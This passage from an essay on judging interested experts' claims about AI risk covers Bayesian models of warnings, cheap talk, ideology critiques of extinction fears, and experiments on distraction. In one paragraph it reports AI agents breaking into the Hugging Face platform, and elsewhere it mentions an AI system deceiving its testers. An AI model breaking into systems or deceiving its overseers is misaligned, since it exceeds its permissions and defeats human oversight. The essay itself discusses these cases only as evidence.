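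Suppose that the five share one motive, such as shares in the same company. There is a 0.5 probability that the motive operates, in which case all five warn whether or not the risk is serious. Otherwise, each gives his honest judgement. The probability that all five warn is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.66, if the risk is serious, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or just over 0.50, if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.33, which brings the listener's probability that the risk is serious to 13 per cent.

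This is lower than the 14 per cent she would reach after one warning. A second warning raises her estimate to 15 per cent, a third returns it to 14, and each one after that lowers it. The estimate falls because honest experts make mistakes and so seldom all agree. Even if the risk is serious, five honest experts will all warn only about a third of the time, whereas five experts with a shared motive will all warn whenever that motive operates. Their unanimity therefore suggests that the motive is operating. The listener should think this 79 per cent likely after one warning and 97 per cent likely after five.

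For the same reason, a dissenter can make the others more believable. If four of the five warn and one denies the danger, the shared motive cannot have been at work, since it would have led all five to warn. The listener can then take every statement at full value, and she ends at 88 per cent. In practice a motive may influence every member of a group but one, so the effect would be weaker. But a company whose employees disagree in public still gives outsiders better evidence than one whose employees all warn or all deny the danger.

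Bovens and Hartmann (2002) proved a general version of this result for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, an unreliable instrument has a fixed chance of reporting "yes" whatever the truth, and an interested warner is the extreme case in which that chance is 1. They showed that when one instrument tests two different consequences of a hypothesis and reports "yes" both times, the second report can lower a scientist's confidence in the hypothesis. This happens most readily when the instrument is probably unreliable, unreliable instruments tend to report "yes", and the tests are weak.

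They also found cases in which a shared source is better than independent ones. If unreliable instruments seldom give positive reports, two positive reports from the same instrument are a sign that it works. In one of their examples, two such reports from a single instrument raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50 to 80 per cent, while two from independent instruments raise it to 77. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objects to treating unreliable sources as random and argues that varied evidence is better after all if they are systematically biased. Someone who warns whenever it serves his interests is systematically biased, so Claveau's version is closer to the accusation that critics make about AI companies.

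People can also share a judgement without sharing a motive. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener has counted the guru's opinion, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru. A follower who agrees with the guru only 40 per cent of the time also adds no evidence if he is no more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

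A second expert's agreement adds evidence if he could have caught the first one's mistake. He may have reached the conclusion from separate evidence, or he may have looked for objections to the first expert's reasons and found no sound ones. Ten researchers who became worried after reading the same book may count as one opinion or as nearly ten, depending on how critically they read it.

*When experts disagree* (2006), a reply to Goldman, argues that his principle about non-independent opinions is not generally true and that his formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower might sometimes add evidence, because someone who cannot assess an argument about AI may still be good at choosing whom to trust. His choice of guru is then evidence about the guru. But this also makes him more likely to agree with a guru who is right than with one who is wrong, so he is not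 a non-discriminating reflector in Goldman's sense.

McGrew (2025) points out in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a speaker who loses credibility by making an improbable claim can regain some of it when others independently agree. In the model, the listener starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that interest decided what a given expert said. His warning raises that probability to 79 per cent, because she thought a serious risk unlikely. It falls to 71 per cent once four others with independent motives have also warned of the risk.

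A list of signatures is not enough to show how strong the evidence is. Readers also need to know whether the signatories have different employers and funders, whether they reached their conclusions separately, and how many people refused to sign. If each disinterested expert had a 0.8 chance of signing when the risk was serious and a 0.2 chance when it was not, organisers who approached 25 of them could expect 20 signatures in the first case and five in the second. Five signatures out of 25 would then be strong evidence against a serious risk, but the published list would look the same if the organisers had approached only five people and all of them had signed.

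### Cheap talk and biased advisers

So far we have assumed that the expert says the same thing however much the listener discounts his word. But he may expect the discount and exaggerate to make up for it. Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", which means statements a speaker can make without expense or penalty, whether they are true or false.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed speaker and a listener who wants something slightly different. They found that the speaker divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in.

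Suppose the right amount of precaution against AI is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The expert knows the value, and he wants the listener to take 10 points more precaution than she would choose if she knew it too. If she believed whatever number he gave, he would add 10, and if she subtracted 10 to correct for that, he would add 20. No exact number can be credible, but "low" and "high" can be, if "low" means below 30 and "high" means 30 or above. The listener then chooses the middle of the range she is told, which is 15 or 65. When the right value is 30, the expert wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 he prefers her to hear "low", and above 30 he prefers "high", so he has no reason to lie.

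The ranges become coarser as the two people's aims diverge. If the expert wants 25 points or more of extra precaution, nothing he says is informative. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives the same result for a speaker who always wants the listener to take one particular action. Game theorists call this outcome "babbling", and it corresponds to a q of 1.

If people choose their published estimates of catastrophic risk to influence an audience, those estimates may contain less information than they appear to. Readers might be able to infer only that someone who warns of a 20 per cent risk thinks the risk is above some low threshold, and that Andrew Ng, who put it at one in 10 million, thinks it is below such a threshold.

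A biased adviser can nevertheless be worth consulting because of his bias. The political scientist Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker may do best to consult someone who leans towards what she already believes, even if other advice is just as easy to get. Myers (1998) applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that when an adviser recommends against a policy he usually favours, leaders learn something a neutral adviser could not have told them.

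An official might think there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is serious and support expensive precautions only if she put that chance above 25 per cent. A warning from an expert who has a 50 per cent chance of warning out of self-interest would raise her estimate to only 14 per cent, so nothing he says could change her decision. A warning from an expert with an equally strong interest in denying the danger would raise it to 31 per cent. If she can consult only one of them, she should choose the second, even though he will usually tell her there is nothing to worry about.

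Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, tested whether people choose advisers in this way. They asked 201 participants to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn after consulting one of two experts. Informed experts told the truth, and uninformed ones always named their favourite colour. In one version, eight of the ten balls were blue. The expert who favoured red was wrong about a blue ball 30 per cent of the time, and the expert who favoured blue was wrong about a red ball 70 per cent of the time. The first expert looks more reliable, but his advice is useless because the ball is more likely to be blue even when he says "red". The second expert's advice is useful because he says "red" only when the ball is red. Participants consulted the second expert in only 24 per cent of decisions, which suggests that they went by reliability and paid too little attention to how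 common each colour was.

*The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) describes a drawback of this strategy. Someone who consults like-minded advisers will mostly hear what she already thinks, and groups who do this can drift further apart. It may be reasonable for a sceptic about AI risk to read only other sceptics and wait for one of them to change his mind, or for a warner to do the same with other warners, but in most years neither will learn much.

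### Unknown motives and arguments that listeners can check

The main difficulty in using this arithmetic is that nobody knows q, and its value matters a great deal when several people speak. Five warnings from people with independent motives raise the listener's confidence from 10 per cent to 96 per cent if q is 0.1, but only to 13 per cent if q is 0.9. Someone who chooses q after deciding whom to believe can get almost any answer she wants.

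Uncertainty about q also makes speakers less independent than they appear. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that money always decides what AI researchers say and that it never does. For one researcher, this is the same as a q of 0.5. But if five researchers warn, her doubt applies to all of them at once, so she should treat them as if they shared a motive, even if they have never met, and end at 13 per cent rather than 46.

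Goldman suggests that a speaker's record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Ordinary people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Similarly, a researcher's predictions about what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year can be checked once that year arrives, and they may show that he tends to err in the direction of his interests. This record is weaker evidence about his forecasts of catastrophe, which depend on judgements about control and human responses as well as capability.

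The speaker's q does not matter for an argument that a listener has checked herself. She also should not count his endorsement as extra evidence if it rests only on what she has already checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. An AI company that publishes its safety tests is closer to verifiable disclosure, so outsiders should ask which tests it ran but did not publish.

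Most people can check only part of a technical argument, but Goldman thinks they can still learn from how experts argue with each other. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, a listener has some reason to think the first side knows more, even if she cannot judge the answers herself. Goldman warns against relying on quick and fluent replies, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Money can buy coaching, so a speaker's interests may still influence a listener who judges by performance.

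## Can a belief be true and still be ideological?

Listeners can discount the word of one or more speakers who have a stake in the matter, but critics of the AI industry often make a broader claim, that talk of extinction is an ideology that protects the industry even when the people who voice it are honest and have thought hard. Ideology critique means criticizing a shared belief by showing that it is defective and that it serves or arises from a social group's position.

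A group can acquire a slanted view without any of its members reasoning badly. Suppose rich donors pay for a hundred studies of how AI might escape human control and two studies of how employers use it to watch their staff. A student with no stake who reads all of them carefully will probably worry more about escape. If chipmakers had paid for a hundred studies of AI's benefits instead, an equally careful student would probably feel reassured. Examining the student's motives would not reveal the slant in either case.

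### Three grounds for criticism

*Theories of Ideology* restates the philosopher Raymond Geuss's distinction between three ways to criticize an ideology. Epistemic critics argue that people form, spread and accept its beliefs through defective processes. Functional critics object to the effects of accepting those beliefs, above all the support this gives to an unjust social order. Functionalists also hold that an ideology exists because it has this effect. That causal claim needs its own evidence. Genetic critics argue that we'll have conclusive reason to reject the ideology once we understand how it arose and spread.

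According to the philosopher Cabezas, people are open to genetic criticism when they embrace an ideology to keep a good opinion of themselves or a dominant social position, often without realizing that this is their motive. An AI researcher might have such a motive whether she thinks she is saving humanity or building a harmless, useful tool.

The philosopher Tommie Shelby, who writes mainly about racism, argues that a bad function or origin does not condemn a belief unless the belief also has a cognitive defect. He defines an ideology as a widely held set of beliefs and implicit judgements that creates or perpetuates injustice by misrepresenting important social realities. For example, an accurate report of a deadly epidemic may help a government extend its emergency powers for years, and some officials may believe the report because they enjoy those powers. Citizens can object to the powers,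 but they would be foolish to stop believing in the epidemic. Racist beliefs are different because they are mistaken, and Shelby expects the domination they support to become less stable if people widely recognize the mistakes.

By Shelby's standard, a critic who says that fear of extinction serves AI companies must also show what is wrong with the fear, and so must a critic who calls a company's reassurances ideological. Shelby keeps the term "cognitive defect" deliberately vague because he thinks "false" does not always describe what is wrong with an ideology. The defect could be an omission. If everything people said in public about future AI were true, but nobody mentioned who owned the data centres, the debate might still give a misleading picture of who has power.

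### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, agrees with much of Shelby's account but doubts that critics can always expose an ideology by pointing to the facts, since a successful ideology helps create the facts that support it. For example, most people who care for children, the disabled and the elderly are women. An employer who notices this might conclude that women are less suited to jobs with tight deadlines. The pattern is real, but it exists partly because earlier employers and families acted on similar beliefs, and he will strengthen it if he acts on his. Haslanger concludes that successful ideology "isn't always false".

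The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi similarly describes ideologies as true and false at once. She prefers to look for contradictions within an ideology rather than judge it by an outside standard. Haslanger also discusses Robin Celikates, who thinks that exposing a hidden interest or arranged evidence is an ordinary part of moral argument. He thinks it stops working when it becomes a general suspicion held by someone who claims to stand outside the argument.

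Some beliefs about AI can become true because people act on them, as Haslanger describes. If investors believe that very powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, they will pay for the data centres and researchers that may produce it. If the United States and China each believe that the other is racing to build it, each has a reason to race.

The belief that AI will escape human control may help to make itself true if it persuades worried people to rush to build the technology first, but it makes itself false if it leads to effective precautions. The opposite belief, that the danger is negligible, can't remove a danger by becoming popular, but it can affect the evidence. If nobody funds tests for dangerous behaviour, very little of it will be found.

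Haslanger's argument therefore gives critics a stronger case against claims that AI development is inevitable than against claims that it is dangerous. Many people who warn of the danger would also reject the claim of inevitability, since anyone who calls for a pause has to believe people can choose not to build a system.

### Critiques of extinction fears

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics research, and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known ideology critique of the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, hope to improve human beings with technology, and longtermists think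 the far future should be a central moral concern.

Their main allegation is about the origin of the ideals behind AGI, which they trace to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics through the history of the ideas and the people who promoted them. They also make a claim about function, that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability while they gather power. They argue, too, that engineers cannot properly test an undefined, all-purpose system for safety. Someone who warns of catastrophic risk could accept that last argument and use it as a reason not to build such a system.

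In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) covers some of the same movements and says more about epistemic defects. He complains that in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that machines far more intelligent than people are possible, and describes how one might take over the world without explaining how it would come to exist. Grba also criticizes a 2002 essay in which Bostrom counted a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that definition has a reason to want advanced AI, which suits the industry.

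This is a fair objection to Bostrom's definition, but it barely applies to the ordinary fear of catastrophe, because people can worry that AI might kill their children without having a theory of humanity's destiny in space.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, makes all three kinds of allegation. By "deep hype" he means promises about a future so vague and distant that nobody can check them, which allows the promoters to keep attracting money and attention for years. He calls fears of extinction "wishful worries", an earlier writer's term for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems. His epistemic allegation is that AGI has no agreed definition and is not technically feasible. He argues that its function is to consolidate private control and support calls for unregulated progress, and he attributes its origin more to financial and political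 agendas than to scientific progress.

His evidence is a collection of statements and documents by prominent people in AI, which he sorts into nine areas of uncertainty. He can show from these that the same executives promise abundance and warn of disaster, but not that the warnings reduced regulation or that people would have worried more about bias and pollution without them. Some of his examples are hard to read as calls for unregulated progress, such as an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky demanded that governments shut down AI development. He also says that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published its open letter calling for a pause six days after Sam Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023, but the letter came out in March.

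His claims about falsity and function are also in tension. He says that AGI is a fiction because it isn't feasible, yet he also says that such fictions help create technologies that do not yet exist. If the second claim applies to AGI, the hype may eventually produce the technology that critics dismissed. Haslanger would not find this strange, but it would then be a serious mistake to dismiss the dangers of AGI on the ground that AGI is impossible.

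Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Shoshana Zuboff, who popularized the term "surveillance capitalism", argue that stories of a machine takeover serve as a distraction. As El Louadi (2025) reports in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, they think these stories divert the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power in a few companies. He quotes Whittaker arguing that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation, so people can see the danger without a forecast about the next decade. The claim about distraction concerns the function of takeover stories, and it could be correct even if a forecast of takeover were correct too.

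El Louadi also claims that the forecast has no empirical support. He writes that no AI system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement as of November 2025. That is evidence about the systems of the time, but the forecasts he criticizes concern later, more capable ones. He sorts risks into "observable" and "speculative" in a way that favours his conclusion. He counts job losses as observable, although his evidence, that more than 300 million jobs are at risk, is also a forecast. He calls the diversion of policy attention and funding a direct and observable consequence of extinction talk, but gives no measurement of either.

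In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) describe fear of AI as a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen used this term for a public alarm in which the media exaggerate an incident, authorities condemn a group as a threat to society's values, and new controls outlast the alarm. In a typical panic, outsiders attack a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI reverses this pattern, because the alarm comes from the executives and investors who sell the product. They argue that the alarm advertises the product's power, draws attention away from pollution and exploited labour, and can justify licensing rules that small competitors cannot afford.

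Luccioni and LaCroix's claims are mainly about what the alarm about AI does and who spreads it. But calling the alarm a panic also implies that it is out of proportion to the harm, which is false if the danger is as great as the people warning about it think. Luccioni and LaCroix also make the epistemic argument that people use "AI" for chatbots, climate models, data centres and imaginary future machines, and so easily move from a claim about one to a claim about another. This is a useful warning, but someone can avoid the problem by specifying which systems she fears and why.

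They support the claim about diversion with headlines and examples, not measurements. Their own account of public opposition to AI makes a strong version of the claim hard to believe. They report that most Americans oppose building more data centres, that this opposition has become one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 midterm elections, and that New York and Thailand have temporarily halted construction. People might have objected even more without extinction warnings, but they still worry about how much electricity and water data centres use.

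One of Luccioni and LaCroix's examples also shows why present and future harm are hard to separate. In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents presented a company's security failure as the unpredictable behaviour of a machine. But even if the company is responsible, the incident can be evidence about how well developers control their systems. A regulator investigating it would be dealing with a present harm and a possible sign of a larger one.

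### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Most of these critiques claim, in some form, that fear of extinction helps companies by changing what people pay attention to. This distraction argument became prominent in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The argument is the easiest part of the functional critique to test.

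Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs, one group about catastrophic risks, one about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI. The control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

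Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. As expected, the headlines about catastrophic risks raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines had distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

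| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of catastrophic headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

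The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, some of which would probably look significant by chance. The only result that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 after the adjustment, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one of them is statistically significant.

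In the third experiment, participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, but rated the two about equal in impact. This is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity, so the impact scale may have measured general worry more than a considered judgement of severity.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about other harms. The results fit Hoes's statement in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

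The experiments did not test competition for news space. The control group read nothing, so the researchers added headlines about catastrophe without taking any others away. A front page has limited room, and an article about extinction may replace one about a biased hiring system. Readers who never see the hiring article might worry less about bias, even though the extinction article did not change their minds about it.

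A participant can rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, but a foundation that funds one cause has less money for another, and a legislature can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individual minds but don't show what happens to funding, expertise, institutional agendas and regulators' attention.

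Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the institutional version. They reconstructed the argument as follows:

1. Talk of extinction from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus legislation on future systems.
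2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the growing fear. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were too, and they usually played risks down. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest AI models and signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

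Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that there may be some trade-offs. Their case is strongest on causation, because critics often see hype and extinction talk together and assume that the talk caused the hype. Their case is weaker on the size of any distraction. They cite evidence that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady while fear of extinction rose, but interest might have grown faster without that fear, and Newsom's decisions are evidence about only one politician.

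One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in rejecting the distraction argument. That might have affected which examples the authors chose, but readers can check whether Newsom vetoed the bill. The distraction argument can also serve interests on the other side. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that current problems deserved our full attention. Meta could gain if governments delayed rules for more powerful AI models.

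Extinction warnings may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that these warnings have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of them work for organizations that campaign or advise on public policy, so they know the problem from experience but may also favour the approach they promote. If they are right, extinction would be a poor choice of subject for a company that wanted to distract the public. The warnings could still divert campaigners' money from work that would have achieved more.

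Researchers could test the institutional claim better by counting articles about present harms before and after a prominent extinction warning, and comparing the change with the change in coverage of other technology topics over the same weeks. They could also check whether foundations that began to fund work on catastrophic risk cut their grants for work on bias or labour, and whether parliamentary committees that held hearings on extinction then held fewer on surveillance. A fall in any of these would support the claim that the warnings distract from present harms. It would not show that companies issue the warnings for that purpose, or that people believe them because they have that effect.

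## What would show that interest caused the belief?

A belief can benefit people who would hold it anyway. A critic who says that AI researchers hold a belief because it benefits them is claiming that, without the benefit, they would not hold it or would hold it less firmly. Nobody can observe what the researchers would have believed in that case, so the critic needs indirect evidence.

### Explaining a belief by its effects

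A functional explanation explains something by one of its effects, as when a biologist says that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, divides such an explanation into two claims. For example, someone who says that talk of extinction persists at AI companies because it attracts investors is claiming that the talk attracts investors and that this effect is why the talk persists. A survey of investors could prove the first claim without showing whether the companies would talk the same way if it were false.

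The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 1978 that Marx's theory of history depends on functional explanations and that such explanations are legitimate. He thought that a thing's benefits can explain it if, as a general law, the thing appears whenever it would be beneficial. People may have good evidence for such a law before they know how it works. Long before Darwin described natural selection, naturalists had reason to think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Similarly, historians might find that firms in dozens of industries warned of their products' dangers whenever warnings would raise money, and hardly ever otherwise. On Cohen's view, they could conclude that money explained the warnings, even if they found no memo ordering one.

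Jon Elster, a social theorist, replied that a critic has to show the mechanism by which the interest produced the belief. People who benefit from a belief may be more likely to hold it because of some third factor. For example, better-paid researchers could be less worried because they know AI systems more closely.

As Ylikoski reports, Elster set five conditions for explaining a practice by its function for a group:

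1. The practice has a certain effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who carry on the practice do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognize the effect, or does not recognize that the practice causes it.
5. The effect keeps the practice going through a chain of causes that passes through the group.

Elster thought most functional explanations in social science fail because social scientists take this feedback for granted. Ylikoski agrees that they must show it, but thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone intends or notices the effect. If companies that sound alarmed attract more investment, and so grow and hire more people who talk the same way, alarm will spread through the industry whether or not the executives know why.

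Cohen also described a case of feedback in which nobody benefits. An air force's suicide missions keep it going by inspiring reckless young people to enlist and fly more of them. Fear of AI could sustain itself in the same way if frightened people write books that frighten their readers, some of whom write more books. Complacency could spread like this too. So a critic who has found feedback still has to show that somebody's interest is part of it.

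Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms gives defenders of functional explanation a better foundation than Cohen's laws do, even though Elster himself saw little place for such explanation in social science.

The philosopher Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, makes the same demand of theories that explain a society's false beliefs by their usefulness to it. Giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, and biologists can support this by describing how individual giraffes survive and breed. Cohen called such a supporting account an "elaborating explanation". Herzog (1997), in *Review of On Voluntary Servitude*, sums up Rosen's opinion of the theory of ideology as "a spectacular mess". Rosen finds no elaborating explanation in Marxist versions of the theory, and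 he doubts that societies generally produce the beliefs they need to survive.

Rosen readily accepts that people form beliefs that suit their own interests. He thinks it is hard to explain why those who lose out accept the same beliefs. An interest-based explanation of an AI executive's opinion is therefore easier to defend than one of the public's. If a schoolteacher fears AI because her fear suits an AI company, the company's interest must somehow affect what she believes, for example through the company's influence over what she reads.

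In *On Mountains and Molehills*, Finlayson (2014) criticizes Rosen's explanation of why oppressed people seldom revolt, which is that each of them waits for others to take the risk. She objects that showing this could explain their inaction does not show that it does, and remarks that magic beans could explain it too. Her objection applies equally to interest-based explanations, which, however plausible, remain hypotheses until someone finds signs that the proposed mechanism operated.

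### Mechanisms and the traces they leave

People cannot simply decide what to believe, as they can decide what to say. Ylikoski therefore infers that interest can change a private belief only indirectly. It may steer the search for evidence, lead someone to cultivate certain habits of mind, or work through wishful thinking. A company has no private beliefs, though it can endorse a claim in public.

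People who speak strategically say one thing in public and say or do another in private. Investigators can look for this discrepancy in internal messages, or by comparing what an executive tells investors with what he tells regulators. Even if they find none, interest may have influenced when he spoke. A scientist can nearly always wait for more evidence before taking a side, so Ylikoski treats the timing, place and strength of a public commitment as separate things to explain. If an executive had feared AI for ten years and then published his fears in the week a competitor released a product, his interest would explain when he published but not why he was afraid.

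With motivated reasoning, a person's private and public views agree, and its sign is a standard of proof that varies with the conclusion. A researcher might accept one experiment in which an AI system behaves safely, but ask for five repetitions of an experiment in which it deceives its testers. This is suspicious, but it does not prove a motive, because a researcher with good reasons to expect safe behaviour should check a surprising result more carefully. To isolate the effect of interest, we would have to compare people who started with the same expectations but had different stakes in the conclusion. Interest may also have influenced which experiments the researcher ran, in which case she might judge every result fairly and the evidence of bias would be in the experiments she did not run.

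If selection explains a group's opinion, its members already differed from other people when they joined, and their views have not changed since. Investigators have to track individuals to test this, because a group's average can change even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a company has 50 worried employees and 50 calm ones, and 40 of the calm ones leave. The worried share rises from 50 to 83 per cent. Surveys of the whole staff before and after the departures would make it look as if working there had made people more worried.

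Funding can change the questions that researchers ask more than the answers they give. In Elster's example, scientists ask a defence department to pay for research they would have done anyway, and it funds the projects that suit it. The country's research then serves military interests, although each scientist can truthfully say that nobody told him what to do. Ylikoski points out that the department chooses projects by the results it expects. A funder who renewed only the grants that had produced welcome results would change the answers as well, even if every scientist was honest. A charity that fears AI or a company that sells it could choose what to fund in either way. Investigators can tell which way a funder chose by comparing how teams with different funders answer the same question, and by finding out who lost their grants.

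### Do analysts invent the interests?

Sociologists of science have argued since the 1970s about whether such traces can be found. A group in Edinburgh set out to explain scientific beliefs by social causes, whether the beliefs were true or false. Two of its members, Barry Barnes and Donald MacKenzie, studied an early twentieth-century British controversy between biometricians and Mendelians. The biometricians measured small, continuous differences between organisms and thought evolution was gradual, while the Mendelians emphasized distinct inherited traits and thought evolution could proceed in jumps.

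Barnes and MacKenzie looked for technical explanations first. They found that the two sides had access to the same kinds of evidence, and that their training did not differ enough to explain the quarrel. Nothing in the science prevented the two sides from waiting for more evidence, or from agreeing that each theory might apply to a different kind of evolutionary change. Barnes and MacKenzie turned to wider social influences, including class interests, only after considering these technical explanations. They connected biometry with eugenics, a programme of planned breeding in which professional people like the biometricians would have an important role.

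Looking for technical reasons first is a good rule, but an argument by elimination has two weaknesses. First, if technical reasons do not explain a belief, friendship, temperament or an old quarrel might explain it as well as class does. Second, the analyst has to judge whether the technical reasons were sufficient, which is what people disagree about in the AI dispute. A sceptic who thinks the arguments for catastrophe are obviously bad will conclude that something else must explain why people accept them, while a warner will answer that the arguments explain it completely. Ylikoski holds that a person's behaviour depends on what she takes to be good reasons, whatever an observer thinks of them. His account suggests that it is fairer to ask whether the arguments persuaded the warner than whether they should have.

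In 1981 the sociologist Steve Woolgar objected that analysts construct the interests to fit the belief. He focused on MacKenzie's study of a dispute between two statisticians, Karl Pearson and Udny Yule, about how to measure the association between variables such as vaccination and survival. MacKenzie had explained Pearson's method partly by his commitment to eugenics. Woolgar argued that an analyst who reads a dead scientist's papers can find many interests in them, pick one that matches the theory, and present it as a pre-existing cause. He wanted sociologists to study how people attribute interests to each other instead of doing so themselves.

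Woolgar also complained that these explanations treat interests as causes that need no explanation, and people as "interest dopes" who merely act them out. Ylikoski replies that every explanation takes something as given, that an analyst can also ask where the interests came from, and that people can change their goals. He thinks Woolgar was really objecting to explanation in general. Ylikoski's reply answers the complaint about dopes well, but a careless analyst could still choose an interest to suit the belief.

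An analyst can avoid that mistake by identifying the interest before looking at the belief, and by accepting that the explanation may fail. According to Ylikoski, for example, by the early 1980s sociologists of science had given up using class interest to explain scientific episodes, because their own case studies showed that it explained little of the detail.

### When every statement fits

Critics of AI companies are especially likely to make the mistake that Woolgar described. They can explain a company's warnings about risk as a way to sell products and its reassurances as a way to avoid regulation, so they have a commercial explanation for whatever it says. If it says nothing, they can suggest that it has something to hide.

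Ylikoski argues that a factor that explains one outcome cannot also explain an incompatible outcome in a similar case. Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang presumably both want to make money, so that wish alone cannot explain both why Amodei warns of catastrophe and why Huang dismisses the warnings. A critic has to find a relevant difference between them, such as that Huang sells chips to many developers while Amodei competes with those developers. That may be the right explanation, but if she thought of it after hearing both men, she has fitted the interests to the statements. She could test it by predicting, before she looks, what the heads of other chipmakers say.

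Researchers have many possible interests, so it is easy to find one that fits a given opinion. Suppose a researcher has five interests (money, career, status, attention and power), and each is as likely to favour alarm as calm, independently of the others. Whatever her opinion, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the five favours it. Finding an interest that matches her opinion is therefore almost no evidence that the interest caused it.

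Under probability theory, a company's warning about AI and its reassurance also cannot both confirm the same suspicion. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that self-interest decides what the company says, and that a warning and a reassurance are equally likely. If a warning would raise her estimate to 80 per cent, a reassurance must lower it to 40, because the two must average 60. If either statement would make her more suspicious, her initial estimate was too low.

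She can make her theory testable by saying in advance when the company will sound alarmed. She might predict that it will stress the danger while raising money and play it down when legislators propose to make developers pay for damage. If the company instead warned those legislators that its products might cause a catastrophe and told investors that the products were safe, that would count against her theory.

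### Seven tests

No single test can separate interest from every other cause, but several together can. Researchers have tried some of these tests on experts in other fields, and a few on AI researchers. A critic who claims that interest caused a belief should specify whose interest and which belief before seeing the results, since otherwise she can reinterpret any unwelcome result.

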